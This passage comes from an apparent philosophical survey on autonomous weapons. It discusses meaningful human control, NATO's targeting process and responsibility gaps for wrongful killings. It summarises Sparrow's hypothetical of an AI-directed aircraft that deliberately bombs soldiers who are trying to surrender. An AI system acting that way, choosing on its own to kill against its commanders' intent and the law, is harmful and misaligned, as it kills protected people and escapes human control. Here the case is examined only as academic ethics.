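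Himmelreich's phrase "all relevantly similar situations" also makes the definition stricter than it looks. If a weapon fails in three launches out of a hundred, its commander doesn't strictly control whether the compound is bombed, unless those three launches count as dissimilar. Himmelreich deliberately leaves open how to decide that. Shepherd's measure would give the commander a score of 0.97, but someone would still have to choose the hundred launches.

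### A soldier who can refuse

Himmelreich compares an autonomous weapon to a soldier under command and cites a US Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military hierarchy constrains its members' autonomy and spreads responsibility across its levels, and that autonomous weapons could operate within the same system.

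But a soldier can refuse an order, while a weapon can do so only in the sense that somebody may have programmed it to hold fire in certain conditions. On Dennett's definition of control, the soldier's ability to refuse reduces the commander's control, because she can't be sure of getting whichever result she wants. If her order rests on a mistake, however, a refusal may produce the result she would have wanted had she known.

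Suppose a commander gives 100 orders to attack, and 10 of them are based on mistakes, such as taking a school for a barracks. A weapon that works perfectly would carry out all 100. A platoon might carry out 85 of the 90 sound orders, failing at the other 5 through fear or confusion, and refuse 8 of the 10 mistaken ones.

| Attacks handled in line with | Weapon | Platoon |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's order | 100 | 87 |
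| What she would have wanted had she known the facts | 90 | 93 |

The weapon gives her more control over whether her orders are carried out, but the platoon gives her slightly more control over whether the attacks serve her purpose. The platoon's advantage depends on how often she is wrong. If she gave only 5 mistaken orders and the rates of refusal and failure stayed the same, the weapon would do better on both counts.

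Soldiers also understand the purpose of an order. A commander relies heavily on that understanding when she gives a broad order, such as "stop the enemy from using this road", because it leaves most decisions to whoever carries it out. A weapon that follows instructions reliably is of little use to her if she can't say precisely what it should do. A narrow order to destroy one bunker at noon requires less interpretation, so reliably following instructions matters more.

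Soldiers can abuse their freedom to loot or take revenge. Commanders restrain them with training, promotion and the threat of a court martial, none of which works on a munition. On the other hand, an army can test a munition thousands of times and rewrite its software, which it can't do to a soldier. But every copy of the software will have the same fault, whereas soldiers in a platoon tend to make different mistakes and can correct one another.

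A soldier who refuses an unlawful order takes control away from the commander but helps the state that made the law control its army. A weapon that obeys every order removes this check on a ruthless commander.

### How an army chooses a target

Himmelreich writes about one commander and one weapon, but a real order to attack comes at the end of a long process. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes this process, based on the alliance's 2008 doctrine. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, sets strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or electric power. The commander of the operation has to ask permission before adding anything to these sets. The rest of the work has six phases, which overlap in practice.

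| Phase | What people decide |
|---|---|
| Analysis of goals | Which effects and tasks would serve the commander's goals |
| Target development | Which targets to attack, whether the intelligence is credible and whether the law allows it |
| Capability analysis | Which weapons could do the job without excessive harm to civilians |
| Assignment | Which unit and weapon to use, and under what restrictions |
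| Planning and execution | The timing, direction and other details, followed by the attack itself |
| Assessment | Whether the attack achieved its purpose |

Lawyers and planners check legality throughout, but mainly when they approve targets and choose weapons. The restrictions on a unit depend on how far the commander trusts it. A commander who doubts that a unit can keep to the rules during an attack can give it narrower orders, and could restrict an autonomous weapon in the same way.

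NATO distinguishes two kinds of targeting. In *deliberate targeting*, the staff have already developed and approved a specific target, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place. *Dynamic targeting* applies when they have approved only a type of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain model, or when an unexpected target appears. Someone must then collect more information and get approval for the individual target before the attack. A munition that searches for vehicles by itself attacks without this individual approval.

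### The pilot who decides little

People who demand human control often assume that today's pilots have it. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that doesn't state official policy, the researcher Merel Ekelhof tests this assumption using an illustrative routine mission rather than the record of a particular flight. Her wider research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

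An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bombs steer themselves to map coordinates by GPS. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of likely damage to civilians and a list of recommended weapons. Other people have gathered the intelligence and checked that the attack is lawful. The pilot flies to within range, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without ever seeing the compound. On a dynamic mission, a pilot may know even less, sometimes not even the type of target.

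It is debatable whether this pilot has meaningful control. Pressing a switch when a computer suggests it may not be an informed decision, or it may be one if the pilot has been told enough about the target and the weapon's effects. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, thinks this is probably the wrong question. The people who set the goals, approved the target and estimated the damage also made critical decisions, some of them before anyone had chosen a weapon. She describes control over the attack as *distributed* among them, and therefore wants any analysis of meaningful human control to start from how militaries actually choose targets.

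This makes the pilot a poor baseline. A rule requiring every operator to have as much control as an F-16 pilot may require very little, but one requiring each operator to personally assess the target and the law may prohibit ordinary bombing.

But the example supports the case for autonomous weapons less than it may seem to. The pilot decides little because others in the pilot's organisation have already decided a great deal, including which compound to bomb. The operator of a munition that patrols a region for vehicles of a certain type may also decide little, but nobody else has chosen the particular vehicle.

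### Whether the procedures are enough

Roorda concludes that states could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and if humans still decide when and how to use each weapon. In his reading, the law of war requires people to make sure that the effects of their attacks are lawful, but doesn't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. People can meet this requirement by sending a weapon with poor recognition only to places where there are no civilians.

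Amoroso and Tamburrini find control at the planning stage too permissive. They say it helps little in dynamic targeting, where the targets aren't known beforehand. They also consider it deeply problematic where civilians are present, because nobody restrains the weapon after launch. Roorda could reply that the capability analysis should rule out using such a weapon among civilians. That answers the concern about civilians, provided the planners judge the weapon correctly.

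Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance, and that rules about who has which duty contribute to control. But they think he assumes too readily that present procedures will work for future weapons. A procedure can require a general to assess an autonomous weapon without making the general able to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including: whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether it needs closer supervision than usual, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained.

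Roorda has a reasonable answer, because generals also rely on specialists to work out a bomb's blast radius. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on responsibility in teams of humans and machines, holds that a responsible commander must understand the purpose, capabilities and limitations of the weapons they use. Good advice from specialists could be enough to give a commander that understanding.

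NATO's procedures depend on the specialists having the answer. They have measured a bomb's blast, which is much the same in every town, but perhaps nobody knows a neural network's error rate in a new town. The capability analysis will then contain a guess. Following every phase correctly doesn't make the guess more accurate, though it may persuade the commander that somebody has checked it. The procedures therefore seem adequate for a weapon with a simple, well-understood sensor, but not for one whose errors nobody can predict.

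### Oversight before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a way to find gaps in such procedures. It divides oversight into three periods (before, during and after a weapon's use) and three layers: the technical layer (the machine), the socio-technical layer (the people who operate it) and the governance layer (the institutions that oversee them). One can then check what oversight exists in each of the nine combinations of period and layer.

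Militaries have control mechanisms in every layer after an attack. They assess the damage, the people involved write an after-action report, and a later review can compare the mission with the rules of engagement. Verdiesen finds gaps while the weapon is in use. Existing mechanisms can limit where and for how long it operates, but its operators may be unable to control the particular actions it takes. The targeting process provides oversight at this stage, but the armed forces run it themselves, and no independent institution monitors the weapon's use.

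An independent monitor could hardly intervene in an attack that lasts seconds, but it might prevent the next one. Suppose a munition mistakes one model of parcel van for a military vehicle. Someone who notices the error after the first strike could protect the other vans by grounding every munition of that type.

Such mistakes are easy to miss, though. Ekelhof's ICRC post notes that the assessment after a strike often establishes only whether the bomb hit, because nobody can reach the place or see it properly. An army would then record the burning van as a success and send out the next munition. All of Verdiesen's boxes can be filled in this way and still lack the information that matters.

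### Directives written in advance

Devitt addresses weapons that act too fast for people to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive, and swarms too large for one person to supervise. She proposes that commanders think ahead and record their thinking in an *advance control directive*. She models this on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

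Preparing the directive takes much longer than signing it. The people with authority work with the weapon during its development, in exercises and in trials, and consult experts. Simulations slow down a fast system so that these people can consider each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they don't lose interest. They then choose which actions the weapon may take in which circumstances, and accept responsibility for them. Devitt calls the result meaningful human *command*, which doesn't require constant direct control. Her method leaves the specific limits for each weapon to those who would use it.

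A directive could greatly help the ship's operator who has 1.25 seconds to consider each incoming missile. Weeks earlier, in port, the captain and her advisers could spend an afternoon deciding how to handle a single case, such as an airliner flying towards the ship with a broken transponder. Their decision would then apply when the ship has only a second or two to respond.

The medical comparison is weaker in other respects. A patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns the deaths of other people, who haven't agreed to it. Doctors also interpret a patient's wishes when something unexpected happens, but a weapon can apply only what somebody has specified. If the weapon has no working link, the commander can't revoke her instructions after launch, even if she has changed her mind.

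The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 shows how decisions made in advance can go wrong. The system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, even though people had set them without time pressure. A simulation might have revealed this if someone had thought to include a friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment. Advance directives give people time to deliberate, but only about the cases they imagine. Such directives therefore probably suit missile defence at sea better than a patrol over a town, where many more things can happen.

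### Control that no single member has

If control is spread over many people, perhaps none of them has it and the organisation does. Himmelreich sets this question aside by assuming that commanders' areas of control don't overlap, but his definition can apply to cases where they do.

Suppose either of two captains can order a strike on a depot, and each will order it if the other doesn't. Neither controls whether the depot is destroyed, because it will be destroyed whatever that captain does. Suppose instead that the strike needs both captains' signatures, and neither captain can count on the other's. Either can prevent the strike, but neither can order it alone. In both cases the captains together have the control that each lacks, since the depot is destroyed if they agree to attack it and survives if they agree not to.

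In real institutions, a group can control something that no member controls alone. The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus, so any member government can keep power stations off the list of targets, but none can add them alone. On a smaller scale, Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a drone crew in which the pilot pulls the trigger while a sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until the missile lands. He finds it unclear whose decision the strike is, but the two plainly control the missile together.

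A group has this control only if its members can reach a joint decision and act on it. Suppose the two captains have lost contact, and each has standing orders to strike if he hears nothing from the other. The depot would burn even if both thought the strike was a mistake. Knowledge raises the same problem. If the programmers know that a munition attacks parcel vans but the commanders don't, the army has the information but can't use it to protect the vans until somebody passes it on.

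This suggests a practical test of control, which is to check how soon, if at all, the army's munitions stop hitting parcel vans after the people with authority decide to spare them. If the change takes a week, the army controls next week's attacks in this respect but not today's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require more, because their tracing condition calls for one individual who both understands the weapon and expects to be held responsible for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company or a state can also have meaningful human control. Requiring an individual makes most sense when assigning blame, because each captain with a standing order to strike could truthfully say that his own choice made no difference.

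Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that asks its operator for permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the time has almost run out, and the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Designers built the system, and a campaign planner made what she regards as the most critical kind of decision by allowing it to strike in remote areas. She does not claim that these contributions add up to meaningful control, and in her example they don't seem to. The designers may have relied on the operator to refuse in time, while the operator assumed that the drone would wait. Either could have discovered the problem by asking the other what the drone would do if nobody answered.

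## Lack of control and moral responsibility for wrongful killing

When a drone kills six noncombatants while its operator is still deliberating, people want to know who is to blame. If the operator, the designers and the planner all lacked control over the attack, perhaps nobody is. Some philosophers think this possibility is reason enough to keep autonomous weapons out of war. Others think that somebody is usually to blame, or that blame is the wrong concern.

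### The control principle

It seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, a day after a mechanic checked them, isn't to blame for hitting a pedestrian. Van de Poel and Sand trace this idea to Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck, and its standard wording to Dana Nelkin, who applies it to every kind of moral assessment. They find Nelkin's version too broad and prefer Sand's: "People are blameworthy only for things within their control."

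A short argument about autonomous weapons follows:

1. People are to blame for a killing only if they controlled it.
2. Autonomous weapons sometimes kill people wrongfully without anybody controlling the killing.
3. So for some wrongful killings, nobody is to blame.

The first step is more plausible if it requires only a little control. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake. Any two doses are enough to poison it. If one person had held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so by Fischer and Ravizza's test none of them controls the outcome. Yet all three seem equally responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which a person passes if their act would make the difference in at least one possible scenario, such as one in which only one of the others pours. They accept that this test may be too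 weak, but the two captains who each had standing orders to strike the same depot would pass it. The claim that nobody controlled an outcome sometimes means only that no single person's choice would have changed it.

According to *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), blame requires not only control but also that the person is a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and knew or ought to have known that the act was wrong. A person may avoid blame because they have a *justification*, such as breaking a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care, or an *excuse*, such as coercion or blameless ignorance. Young children have an *exemption* because they aren't yet moral agents.

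### Programmer, commander and machine

Matthias made this kind of argument about learning machines in general. The best-known version about weapons is in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Himmelreich's drone bombed such a column by mistake, but Sparrow's aircraft does so deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because killing them would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime.

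Sparrow adds the premise that people can fight a just war only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He says that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the victims died. Responsibility is also needed in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if no one is responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that there are accidents for which nobody could justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

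He then considers who might be responsible for bombing the column. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' code, so blaming them would eventually be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

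A commander who sends an autonomous weapon accepts a risk, much as a gunner accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this makes the commander responsible if the weapon is merely unpredictable, and he says the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons in this respect. But armies want smarter weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than artillery, so their autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. In Sparrow's view, a fully autonomous weapon really chooses its targets, and its orders influence its actions without determining them. He thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for those choices.

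The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person whose destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place. Lauwaert and Oimann agree in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that it would be absurd to hold today's machines responsible, because praise and blame can't affect them, but they point out that moral practices have changed before.

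Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies attack radio links. He also sees a version of the problem when a pilot relies on AI to label targets, since the pilot may act on a wrong label.

He ends with a dilemma. If nobody is responsible for what the weapon does, using it is unfair to the people it kills. If the army holds the commanding officer responsible, that is unfair to the officer, who didn't control the weapon.

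### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow finds the same problem with child soldiers. A child can make decisions, so the adults who send a child into battle don't fully control what the child does. But children don't understand the moral meaning of killing well enough to be responsible for it. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, so unreliability isn't the main problem. Sparrow thinks machines are likely to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for what they do but not moral agents themselves.

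The comparison may count against Sparrow's conclusion. An adult who gives a child a rifle and sends the child into a village is surely to blame, and more so because the child can't be held responsible for what follows. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But human soldiers are as autonomous as anyone, and an officer who encourages them to commit a massacre shares the blame. In a note, Sparrow calls his assumption an oversimplification and accepts that others may be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts. This seems enough to blame whoever armed the child, and perhaps whoever launched the aircraft.

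He could reply that these people are to blame for taking a terrible risk, not for the particular killing. His premise about war requires that someone can answer for each death. If answering for the risk were enough, as Himmelreich thinks, the argument would rule out only the reckless use of autonomous weapons, not autonomous weapons as such.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, accuse Sparrow of inconsistency. They say he later argued that the state should require people to use self-driving cars once these are much safer than human drivers, and that the makers should answer for crashes. They ask why the makers of weapons can't answer for wrongful strikes in the same way. One possible reason is that a car's maker intends it to kill nobody, while a weapon's maker intends it to kill some people and spare others. That might explain why it matters more that someone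 answers for deaths in war, but it doesn't explain why makers could answer for cars and not for weapons.

### Whether responsibility gaps exist

A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it more exactly. An artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that this can't happen, because the definition is incoherent:

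1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There is a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

The argument has a small gap, because the definition rules out blaming a human but not blaming the machine. If the machine were a moral agent, it could be to blame, and both halves of the definition would be true. The contradiction arises only if the machine isn't a moral agent, though nearly everyone believes that weapons aren't.

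Someone who argues that responsibility gaps exist could also define them differently. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the amount that robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. Such a mismatch is possible, but it may show only that the intuitions are wrong, so it wouldn't by itself be a reason to ban anything.

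The more useful part of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's case explains why people believe in responsibility gaps. People sometimes assume that a terrible event must be someone's fault when it was a blameless accident. They also overlook *indirect* blame, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. Sometimes the person to blame isn't the one who did the harm, as when somebody sabotages another person's car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to what they call a machine's *enablers*, including its designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. So is anyone who builds a machine to do something wicked in the hope of escaping blame.

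The list of enablers doesn't mention users, but the reasoning also applies to commanders. An officer who launches a munition over a crowded town without asking about its error rate is somewhat like a driver who decides to drink.

They also object to Sparrow's remark that a human who bombed the column would face charges. In their view, a machine without moral agency should be compared to a young child, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong if a young child escapes blame. Sparrow also compares weapons with children but draws the opposite conclusion, because he is thinking of children whom adults have armed. The two positions are compatible, because the adult can be to blame for making the killing possible even though the child isn't to blame for it and nobody should wish otherwise.

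Some disagreement remains over deaths for which no one is to blame. Sparrow tolerates them if they are exceptional, but not if a weapon typically causes them, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept them whenever the risk was low enough. If careful armies with well-made weapons still regularly killed the wrong people, Sparrow would condemn the weapons because no one could be held responsible for the deaths. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would first ask whether the risk had been acceptable.

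### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is control. They say an agent has a *control gap* when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or, failing that, ought to emulate. Moral control is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A machine emulates it by behaving as if it could respond to moral reasons, even though it can't. A munition that attacks ambulances therefore has a control gap even if it understands nothing about medicine or war.

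This definition attributes control to the machine. Earlier accounts of control concerned whether a person could make a weapon do what they wanted, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks ask whether the weapon behaves well enough. A weapon might have no control gap even if nobody could recall it, and a perfectly obedient drone might have a large one if it would bomb a hospital on command.

"The Concept of Control and Autonomous Weapons" explains how much control is enough in terms of risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. By contrast, a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes has done nothing blameworthy, however dreadful the result, because the risk she imposed was acceptable. Likewise, an artificial agent has a control gap if and only if it poses an unacceptable risk for an agent of its type.

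From this they derive a *duty of moral control*, a duty to prevent or close control gaps. Moral agents have this duty concerning themselves, and a machine's enablers have it concerning the machine. It is a second-order duty, meaning a duty to ensure that the agent can fulfil its other duties, such as not attacking people who have surrendered. People can violate it before anyone is hurt. An engineer who approves a munition that attacks ambulances is to blame for that as soon as she approves it, even if the munition never encounters one. If it does, she also becomes indirectly to blame for the deaths.

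The paper describes four ways to close a control gap. The machine might become a moral agent, though no weapon is close to that. Its operators can have meaningful human control, so that they can understand it and intervene. The other two ways leave the machine's moral abilities as they are and reduce the risk, which lowers the control it needs. Engineers can add safety barriers, such as a fuse that disarms a munition after ten minutes, and regulators can restrict where people may use it. By this account, a navy that sends a simple munition over an empty, closed area of sea may have closed the gap without improving the munition.

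### Fewer mistakes than humans

The definition raises the question of how low the risk must be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report an objection to their account from Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, that it would admit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans. They reply that the standard for machines may be higher. People may forgive certain flaws as part of being human, but needn't forgive similar flaws in a machine if its makers could have removed them.

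Suppose that human crews wrongly hit civilian vehicles in 40 of every 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 30. Of those 30 strikes, 20 result from a fault in how the weapon recognises vans, which engineers could fix in a few weeks. If the weapon only had to do better than humans, it would pass, and all 30 strikes would count as accidents. It would fail a standard that required removing every fault that reasonable effort could remove. Under that standard, only 10 of the strikes would be acceptable, and the people who left the fault in place would be to blame for the other 20.

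This answers the objection as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report it. But the 2023 version of Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's paper, which responds to an earlier statement of the theory in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), contains a different objection. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke imagine an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues. If she does something morally wrong, her good record doesn't make it an accident. Likewise, no error rate could make a wrongful strike an accident. A higher standard doesn't answer this objection, because it only changes how many of the 30 strikes count as accidents.

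The employee example assumes that someone has committed a moral wrong, which is the point in dispute. The sober driver also has a good record, and she isn't to blame for her crash because she did nothing wrong on this occasion. The employee could have chosen not to do wrong, whereas perhaps nobody could have prevented one of the 10 remaining strikes without giving up the weapon. Still, the objection is a useful warning against inferring from a weapon's good overall record that a particular strike was blameless.

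Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own solution is to hold the user responsible. They argue that society grants freedom of action only to those who can answer for how they use it. A machine can't answer for its actions, so it acts on a freedom borrowed from whoever uses it for their own ends. In war, that means the military leaders, president or state using the weapon. If the makers were reckless or negligent, they are responsible instead.

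They describe the user's responsibility as restricted. They compare the user to someone who helps an old man load furniture into a car, without suspecting that it is stolen. They think the helper can be held responsible for contributing to the theft, though not as if he had stolen the furniture himself. Many people would say he isn't to blame at all, but that he ought to tell the police what he knows and help the owner get the furniture back. If that is right, the user of a careful, well-made weapon may owe the victims an explanation and compensation without deserving blame.

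### Different kinds of responsibility

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish between blame, explanation and other things people mean by responsibility. They think AI can create or widen four responsibility gaps. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to a munition that has destroyed a parcel van.

| Gap | What people should be able to do | Example |
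|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame someone for wrongdoing | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explain their reasons to one another | The commander can't tell the driver's family why the munition chose the van |
| Public accountability | Make public officials explain their actions | A minister can't answer parliament because a private contractor's analysts made the main choices |
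| Active responsibility | Recognise and fulfil a duty to prevent harm | The engineers think only about technical performance |

These gaps can occur without learning machines. Large organisations already cause harms to which so many people contribute that each has an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that when people can regularly avoid blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

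Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke find the extra distinctions distracting, because after a serious harm people mainly want to know whom to blame. But determining whom to blame may leave the other problems unsolved. A court might convict an engineer of negligence even if nobody can explain why the munition attacked one van and ignored the next. An army may also be able to explain a strike in full and find that everyone behaved well.

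In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* exists when control isn't distributed as it should be, for example if a contractor's analysts can change a munition's target profile but the commander who will use the munition can't.

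Veluwenkamp's proposal deliberately addresses a different problem. Lauwaert and Oimann insist that the original problem isn't about knowledge. A responsibility gap in the original sense would mean that nobody was responsible, however thorough the inquiry. By contrast, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people had contributed through negligence or bad design, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. Veluwenkamp's proposal has a practical advantage, because armies can make culprits easier to identify by keeping better records, and can correct a bad distribution of control by changing who has authority over what. It is less helpful to someone who, like Sparrow, fears that there may be no culprit.

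### Responsibility without control

Van de Poel and Sand accept the control principle for blame, but not for every kind of responsibility. Suppose you are talking to someone and suddenly slap them. They can fairly ask you why, even if it turns out a seizure moved your arm. To demand an explanation, they need only a reasonable suspicion that you were in control. Some philosophers think that causing the harm may also be enough to give you a duty to put it right, for instance by calling a doctor.

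Responsibility for the future works differently again. The director of a bus company is responsible for passengers' safety, which means making sure the drivers are qualified and the buses are sound. She needs to know a process that will keep passengers safe in normal circumstances, and be able to monitor it and intervene. She doesn't have to be able to prevent every accident, such as one caused by a storm.

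People can also *take* responsibility for things they don't yet control, if they can reasonably expect to gain control. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't install speed bumps, but she can organise her neighbours or stand for the city council. If she takes responsibility for the problem, she acquires a duty to seek the control she needs. They regard taking responsibility in this way as usually admirable and not required, though it may become a duty if the problem is serious, or if the person is unusually able to solve it or has some connection with it, such as authority in that area.

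An officer whose munition has destroyed a parcel van seems to meet all three conditions. She may have no authority over the software, but she can report the error, refuse to launch more munitions of that type near a road and press for new tests. This differs from what some philosophers call "blank check" responsibility, in which a senior officer agrees in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call that scapegoating. It gives relatives someone to hold responsible but, unlike taking responsibility in van de Poel and Sand's sense, doesn't oblige the officer to improve anything.

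### Two versions of one strike

Suppose a munition with no radio link destroys a parcel van and kills its driver. In the first version, the maker's engineers had seen the munition attack such vans in trials but left this out of the manual, so the commander, who read it carefully, had no way of knowing. Nearly everyone discussed here would blame the engineers. Sparrow allows blame for negligent designers, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count them as enablers, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold makers responsible if they were reckless or negligent.

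The accounts disagree about the second version, in which the munition learned to attack the vans only after the army had begun using it. The engineers had tested it thoroughly and warned the army that it might sometimes pick the wrong targets, and the commander planned the attack carefully.

| Account | What the verdict depends on | Relevant control | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Whether the munition really chose its target | Control over the munition's choice | The commander if it didn't choose, nobody if it did |
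| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Whether the risk was acceptable | The munition's own control, which its enablers should secure | Nobody if the risk was acceptable, otherwise the enablers |
| Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke | Who used the munition for their own ends | None over the particular strike | The user, in a restricted sense |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Whether anyone could have predicted or avoided the strike | Control spread over many people | Possibly nobody, but others may still owe explanations |
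| Van de Poel and Sand | Whether anyone had guidance control | Guidance control for blame, less for other duties | Only someone with guidance control |

Investigators can use Veluwenkamp's two narrower concepts to ask whether there is a culprit they haven't identified and whether the right people had control over the munition, but the concepts don't add a verdict.

Some of these disagreements are about facts. An inquiry could estimate the munition's error rate, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need to know, and find out what the engineers could have predicted. It is much harder to see how it could establish whether the munition "really" chose the van. Sparrow admits that the sense in which a weapon could have attacked something else remains somewhat mysterious. Since his verdict on the commander depends on that sense, his argument is hard to apply to any actual weapon.

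The accounts also differ about what someone must control. The commander didn't control whether the munition struck this van, but she controlled whether to accept the risk of such a strike. Himmelreich would hold her answerable for that, and Sparrow would agree if the weapon is merely unpredictable.

The last disagreement is moral, and even a perfect inquiry would not resolve it. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk was acceptable and that no reasonable precaution would have saved the driver. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call her death an accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would still hold the army responsible in their restricted sense. Sparrow would say that the army shouldn't use the weapon if deaths like hers are typical of it.

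### Whether control or responsibility comes first

One can define control as whatever kind of control a person needs in order to be responsible, as Veluwenkamp's earlier definition of meaningful human control does. The control principle is then trivially true. It means that people are to blame only for things over which they have the kind of control that blame requires. Nobody could use it to show that a commander is blameless, because we would have to know whether she could be to blame before we knew whether she had that kind of control.

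Sparrow's argument has a similar weakness. He says that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, and that if somebody else is responsible, the agent wasn't autonomous in that act. An opponent who blames the commander can therefore deny that the weapon was autonomous in Sparrow's sense. To avoid this, Sparrow needs a test of autonomy that doesn't depend on who is responsible.

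The theory of control gaps is also circular if we determine acceptable risk by looking at blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer that the sober driver's risk was acceptable from her not being to blame for the accident. If we did the same for weapons, we would have to decide whether anyone was to blame for a strike before we could tell whether there was a control gap, and then use the gap to explain the blame. A state can avoid this circularity by setting the acceptable risk in advance, as it does for drivers with a legal blood alcohol limit. For example, it could refuse to field any munition that wrongly attacks more than a stated share of civilian vehicles in realistic trials. People would argue about the figure, but they could do so before the munition was used.

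The other approach is to define control without reference to responsibility, as Dennett and Shepherd do, and then ask how much of it responsibility requires. Examples can then refute the control principle, and philosophers can revise it. The poisoned lake counts against a version that requires each person's act to be decisive, and the drunk driver counts against one that requires control at the moment of the crash. Fischer and Ravizza adjusted their account of control to fit judgements about blame, but this isn't viciously circular, because they state the result mostly in other terms, such as responsiveness to reasons. Their ownership condition mentions blame, but it requires only that a person see herself as a fair target of blame, which she can do without being to blame for anything.

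In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) treat the debate about responsibility gaps as one about metaphysical priority, or which things are more basic than others. They conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. That may be true of the puzzle about blame, but technology still affects how much control people have.

For weapons, it seems better to define control independently of moral responsibility. An army can test in advance whether a commander can keep a munition from hitting a van, but not whether she would deserve blame for failing to. An independent definition also lets us say that an officer who had no control over a strike is still to blame for it, because she carelessly gave up the control she had when she launched the munition.

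## How diplomatic and military rules define human control

An army can test whether a commander can keep a munition away from a van, but it also needs a rule for how much of this ability is enough. Governments, campaigners and scholars have been writing such rules since at least 2012. The rules list what people must know or be able to do but rarely define control, so readers have to infer from the list what kind of control the writers meant.

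### Four sets of requirements

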